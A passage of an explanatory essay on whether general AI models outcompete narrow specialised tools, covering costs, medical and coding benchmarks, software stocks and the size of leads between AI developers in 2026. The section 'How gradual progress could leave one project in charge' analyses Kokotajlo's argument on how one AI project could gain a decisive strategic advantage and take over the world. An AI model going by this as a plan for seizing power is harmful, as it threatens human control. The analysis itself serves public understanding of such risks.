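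Cheaper computing has the opposite effect. If both models became ten times cheaper to run, the saving on each complaint would also fall to a tenth, and the company would need 2.1 million complaints again. How far agents specialise therefore depends on whether the cost of building small models falls faster than the cost of running large ones.

### A narrow model that beats the leaders

Running costs matter less if the narrow model does the job badly. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition, offers a bet that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform a single general system on any real business or military goal, given the same data and computing power. It argues that a general system would need more training and checks, and would take longer to answer.

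A recent experiment shows how well a narrow model can do on the right task. AI models run on graphics chips using small programs called kernels, which each do part of the calculation. Two kernels that give the same answer can run at very different speeds, depending on how they divide the work and use the chip's memory. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write scripts that make kernels faster.

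The researchers first used conventional search software to find good scripts, which gave them more than 100,000 training examples. Some examples started from an unimproved kernel, while others also included a mediocre script for the model to improve. The model then practised writing scripts, earning a small reward for getting partway to a working kernel and a bonus for speed only if the kernel also gave the right answer. On new tasks, its first attempt produced a correct kernel about 91% of the time. It beat six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on both correctness and speed, although each had hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

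The large models had no special training for this task, so the experiment doesn't show that the small model would still beat them if they had the same training. The small model also relied heavily on general models. Tang and colleagues started from a general coding model, and another general model, Kimi K3, wrote the explanations in the training examples. Few other tasks have training data that is so easy to check. A computer can check a kernel's answer and time it within moments, but it can't check a marketing plan that way.

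On other tasks, the result can depend on which general model the specialist is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to detect anxiety in social media posts scored 0.812, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846. Testing only one of these general models could therefore be misleading.

### When specialised models fall behind

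Many specialised models are general models with extra training, so they start with the general model's abilities. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in financial documents. Two models trained for finance, Fin-R1 and Dianjin-R1-7B, did substantially worse than Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, which scored about 40%. According to the study, the underlying model largely sets the limit on what financial training can achieve.

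Extra training can do harm, though in medicine it usually helps. *Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical tests, found that medical training improved models on most of them. One exception, Baichuan-M3, scored slightly below the general model on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 with medical training understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

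Comparing a specialised model with the model it was trained from shows whether the extra training helped, but a buyer also has to consider newer and larger general models. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and beat every specialised medical model. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

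The maker of a specialised system may therefore have to repeat the extra training whenever a much better general model comes out. In the break-even formula, *a* would then be a recurring expense instead of a one-time one. Coding agents could keep that expense low by preparing the data and running the training, but someone would still have to test each new version.

Giving a general model the right documents may work as well as training it for a specialty. *MedMeta* (2026) tested whether models could reach the conclusions of medical reviews that combine many studies. AI judges rated MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, above the general Gemma model when neither had the source material. When both models had it, neither doctors nor AI judges found a significant difference between the two models.

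### Which AI gives doctors better answers?

Medicine also has some of the best direct comparisons of finished products, and their results conflict. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with specialised assistants for doctors, and eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports the results, which were later published in *Nature Medicine*. On medical licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, while the two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was wider in realistic conversations, where the three general models scored between 77% and 88% and the specialised products scored just over 60%.

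In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer wrote that the study's design had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that general models might really score highly on standard tests. The journalist Simon Spichak notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patient outcomes.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They asked 149 practising doctors to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without saying which system had written each one. The questions included 620 real ones from doctors. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence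 also came first for usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily doctors could check its answers.

OpenEvidence supplied the 620 questions from its own users and sent out the surveys, which may have favoured its product. Its lead for accuracy was smaller among doctors without an OpenEvidence account and fell to 14 points on questions from a public test, but it didn't disappear in either case. AI judges that saw the same pairs of answers mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, so replacing doctors with AI judges wouldn't by itself explain why the two studies disagree. The studies also used different questions and scoring methods.

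A specialised product can be better without containing a better model. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's success to careful engineering for one group of users. Its largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. The *MedMeta* result suggests that a general model might close some of that gap if its maker connected it to the same medical literature.

The economist Joshua Gans offers another reason buyers might want a specialised product. In his model, described by Econlib, making an AI larger improves its average performance, but the AI can still fail on a task that looks very similar to one it does well. Buyers usually see only average scores, though they need to know whether the system will work for them. A lawyer might see that a general model handles contracts well and not expect it to get an ordinary clause wrong. A narrow product is worth more than its test score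 suggests if its maker has already looked for such failures.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of AI history, discussed in the same article, is that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built around human expertise. But a general method can still produce a narrow product, such as AlphaZero.

### Paying less for more mistakes

A cheaper system can cost more overall if it fails more often. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On coding tasks that Amazon (2026) drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo succeeded 65.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 85.3%. Ergo cost $1.41 per task on average, about 10% less than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival open-weight model.

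Suppose, purely for illustration, that Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much as Ergo, or $14.10 per task. A customer then saves $12.69 on each task by choosing Ergo, but the chance of failure rises by 19.9 percentage points. The saving disappears if each failure costs more than

$12.69/0.199 ≈ $64.

At an engineer's wage of $60 an hour, this is a little over an hour's work. Ergo would be cheaper if an automatic test caught every failure and an engineer could fix each one in ten minutes, but not if finding and repairing a typical failure took an afternoon, in which case Opus 5.5 would be cheaper.

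Amazon designed Ergo for coding and agent work, but it isn't a narrow tool, since it also scored 86.2 on a test of professional tasks, against 90.8 for Opus 5.5. The same calculation would apply to a cheap narrow tool, though, and Amazon's tests show why the answer depends on the task. Ergo slightly outscored Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, by 74.2% to 71.3%. On Amazon's longest tasks, it succeeded only 20.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Opus 5.5. Buyers may find cheap models good enough for short, easily checked jobs and still pay for the best general model when a job takes days.

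### Competing with customers and clones

Coding agents make narrow software cheaper to build, but also cheaper to copy. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source project to recreate 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days, its developers and their agents produced more than 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the saved changes listed an AI as co-author. The developers' plans rated the typical program as about 50% ready for real work, so the project is better evidence of how fast people can copy a program's features than of how fast they can replace the program.

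A successful copy doesn't always take customers from the original. Bruno, a free alternative to the programming tool Postman, grew from almost no tracked installations to 75,820 a year, or 54% of Postman's total. But Postman's installations grew too. Bruno also predates ChatGPT, so AI may not explain its success.

In a 2026 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 77% of developers who build software for their own organisation said they built small scripts, and only 19% said they were replacing paid suppliers. National statistics could miss some of the growth in in-house software, because statisticians value it by what firms pay their developers. If agents let the same staff build twice as much, the official figure stays the same.

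General AI can also replace a narrow product without anyone building another one. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found no new ones for QuillBot, which rewrites sentences. People may not need a new alternative because chat assistants can rewrite sentences too, but the study didn't measure how often people use them for this.

Investors worried about both kinds of competition in early 2026. Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law and finance. In Barnett's terms, it had already paid for the general system and was now paying only to adapt it. Shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15% in a day, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). Investors also feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications.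 An index of American software and services companies fell more than 26% from late January to its lowest point in April, according to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026).

By October the index had recovered to its highest level since November 2025, and analysts had raised their forecast of the industry's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. But the recovery was uneven. Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* reports that cyber security shares had risen 66% since the start of the year, while the share prices of design-tool makers were still lower relative to expected profits. The typical software company's share price had fallen from about 27 times its expected yearly profits to about 17 times.

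Investors therefore seem to have become less confident about profits several years away, even though current profits held up. Share prices can't show whether general assistants, cheap clones or customers building their own tools worried them more. The recovery wasn't secure. CNA's *Salesforce tumbles on gloomy outlook, drags down software stocks* reports that Salesforce fell 10.5% on December 3 after a disappointing revenue forecast, and Workday, Autodesk and Intuit each fell more than 5%.

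Some software companies have responded by working with the makers of general AI. Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026) reports that shares in several firms rose in February after they agreed to develop plug-ins with Anthropic. Two of these firms, FactSet and LSEG, provide financial data that a general assistant can't produce by writing better code.

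Many narrow products also depend on general models. Legora, which sells AI software to lawyers, relies on models from developers like Anthropic, according to The Edge Singapore, and Anthropic now offers a legal tool of its own. Such a supplier can profit from a narrow product while competing with it. A firm in Legora's position could reduce its dependence by adapting an open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, which businesses can modify and redistribute without paying for a licence, according to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026). The firm would avoid the cost of creating a general model, but Ergo did much worse than Opus 5.5 on Amazon's longest tasks.

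## How large and lasting a lead would have to be

A firm that rents its AI from a competitor is in serious trouble only if nobody else offers anything nearly as good. Whether anyone does depends on how far ahead the best developer is, and for how long. A lead of a few weeks might win some contracts, but it would have to last until the developer could overcome every government on Earth to become a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

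### How gradual progress could leave one project in charge

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead that large could arise even if progress speeds up gradually and many companies share in it. People often assume it would require one AI to suddenly improve itself far beyond all the others. Kokotajlo assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a forecast he attributed to Christiano. Even in that scenario, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

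He began with how much a technological lead has helped in war. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. Using the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, he guessed that Germany in 1939 had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of about 1910. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

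Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 published discoveries, and the leader has 100 secret ones while its closest rival has 60. The leader is ahead, with 1,100 discoveries to the rival's 1,060, even though other people made most of the discoveries it uses.

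The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its own bomb four years after the United States. He also thought a project could survive for years without selling its discoveries, as DeepMind had done with funding from its parent company.

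### When the follower speeds up too

A few months later, he realised that he had confused two measures of a lead: how many discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks, and how long the follower would take to catch up. If everyone's research speeds up, the follower can make the missing discoveries sooner.

He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for published research, the gap in seconds shrinks.

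Suppose an AI company is three months ahead of its rival when its research becomes ten times as fast. The table shows where the two companies stand three months later.

| When the rival also becomes ten times as fast | Gap, in months of ordinary progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 30 months | 30 months |
| Three months after the leader | 30 months | 3 months |
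| At the same time as the leader | 3 months | About 9 days |

A three-month lead can therefore become a gap of 30 months of ordinary progress, unless the rival speeds up at the same time. If the rival speeds up three months after the leader, the gap is still 30 months, but the leader has only three months to use it.

Thirty months is also far less than the 30 years in Kokotajlo's historical comparisons. For a three-month lead to equal 30 years of ordinary progress, research would have to be 120 times as fast as usual. Estimates for 2026 are far lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI has made Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. At 1.9 times, a three-month lead equals 5.7 months of ordinary progress. The comparison is rough because a year of progress in AI may matter more or less in a war than a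 year of progress in shipbuilding.

Kokotajlo conceded that his mistake overturned his main argument and that a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely progress is shared. He still expected that a single company would gain such a lead if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Other critics doubted that anyone could afford the secrecy, because a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research. In an economy growing very fast, investors rich enough to fund a secret project one year might be too poor to compete three years later. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for the project. Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies now earn much of their money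 this way, so they lose less income by keeping their methods secret than the critics feared.

The leader's rivals might also join forces. Kokotajlo thought a coalition large enough to overtake the leader would struggle to keep its own research secret. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength to form instead. But then none would have a decisive lead, so his reply partly concedes the objection.

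His historical examples also involve countries, which have armies and factories. A company 30 years ahead in AI might have neither, so it would need time to build them or a government willing to lend them.

### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Followers can catch up by using the leader's work. They can rent its models to write their code, read its published methods and hire its engineers. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Some developers give their models away. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Baidu published the weights of a new model in November.

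Falling prices limit what a lead is worth to customers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A customer who needs only last year's best performance can soon buy it cheaply from a company behind the leader.

The leader can try to prevent rivals from using its work. When Anthropic released an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, it included safeguards to stop outsiders from using the model to develop leading AI systems. Its own researchers were using Fable and the more powerful Mythos to automate much of that work, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage. It originally hid the safeguards from users but disclosed them after widespread protests.

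Restrictions like these could lengthen Anthropic's lead over a weaker AI company, though they do little against a rival whose models are just as good. They don't necessarily widen the gap between general AI and narrow tools, because the maker of a sales forecaster can still rent Fable to improve its product.

Computer chips are harder to copy than ideas. A follower that steals a training method still needs chips to run it, so a leader with a large stock of them can stay ahead even after its secrets leak. But followers find ways to get chips too. Stewart describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia. Owning more computing power than everyone else combined would also be extremely expensive. One of Kokotajlo's critics pointed out that such a project would already account for a large share of the world's spending.

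A research lead can grow by itself if better AI speeds up work on the next model. How fast it grows depends on the difference between the companies' research speeds. If one company's research is 1.9 times as fast as normal and its rival's is at normal speed, the gap grows by 0.9 years of ordinary progress every year. If the rival's research is 1.7 times as fast as normal, the gap grows by only 0.2 years.

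### Gaps between developers in 2026

When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, it scored 174 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, five points above the previous record. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI reported that the two models were roughly level. Since OpenAI can't have done four months of research in eight days, it must have been nearly level with Anthropic already, and the five-point gap mostly reflected which company released its model first.

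The leaders were also close in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. That three-point gap is less than three months of progress at the usual rate.

Which company is ahead also depends on the task. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The Hindustan Times article on Fable 5.2 reports that the model scored 69.9% on a programming test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (65.5%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (61.2%). On a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

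In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering 11 valuable fields, including chip design and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. If fast programming produces a lasting lead, the best model overall may not be the one that gains it.

Some leads disappear when models run at a lower setting. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with a score of 65 at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, it ties with its rivals at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A buyer may also care more about price than about a few points. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work,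 at about 5% of the cost per task.

Open-weight models are further behind. The best of them in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Its score is between those of two models OpenAI released in March and April, which puts it six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

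The lag may be greater in everyday work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The leading closed models did better, but none could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later found that these two newer models also fell short of the standard for an employee.

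### Models the public can't test

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked some requests. Artificial Analysis found that an older model answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks.

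Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the public version, so Fable 5.2 is a fairly good guide to its abilities outside the restricted subjects. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

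Companies also use models internally that no customer can apply to use. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic is for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2. METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Public scores could therefore be least informative about AI research, the ability that matters most for a growing lead.

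Unreleased models don't necessarily give a company a hidden lead, because every leading company may have them. Suppose two companies' public models are equally good, but one company releases its models a month after finishing them and the other waits five months. If both improve at the same rate, the company that waits longer is about four months ahead in private. If both wait equally long, the public scores fairly reflect the gap between them, even though both have better unreleased models.

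### Ahead of whom?

Nearly all of these measurements compare one general model with another, so they can't show whether general AI is pulling ahead of narrow tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could remain evenly matched for years while their models replaced thousands of specialised products. One of them could also build a far better model than the others while companies selling narrow tools thrived by paying to use it.

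RoboDojo is a rare test that shows both the gap between general and purpose-built systems and the gap between rival general models. Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built systems on it and scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 29.8%, so Anthropic was also far ahead of OpenAI. But RoboDojo is a simulation. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which is built for robots, sorted parts with a 96% success rate. In law, the general version of GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, by OpenAI's account, and OpenAI's specialised version scored higher still.

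For general AI to win a market, it has to stay better or cheaper than narrow tools long enough for customers to switch. No single AI company has to be ahead of the others. If a hospital takes 18 months to adopt a new system, a general product that is only six months ahead may lose its advantage before the hospital finishes switching, because the maker of the old product could rent a similar model and catch up. For one company to win the market, it would also have to stay ahead of other general AI developers. In November 2026, a nominal four-month lead lasted eight days.

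A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over governments as well as companies, in abilities that matter in a conflict. Such an advantage might not require general AI. One reader of Kokotajlo's argument imagined a program as narrow as a chess engine but exceptionally good at choosing targets in a nuclear war. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could use it. The reader doubted that the first country to get such a program would risk an attack.

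Drexler's hope for "unopposed preparation" also depends on a lead, since responsible people would need powerful services well before anyone else could build a dangerous agent. Makers of specialised tools, however, don't have to be ahead of general AI developers, provided they can rent a leading model or download one that is good enough. A six-month lag would matter little to a firm that makes software for booking haircuts, but it could ruin one that sells protection against the latest cyberattacks.
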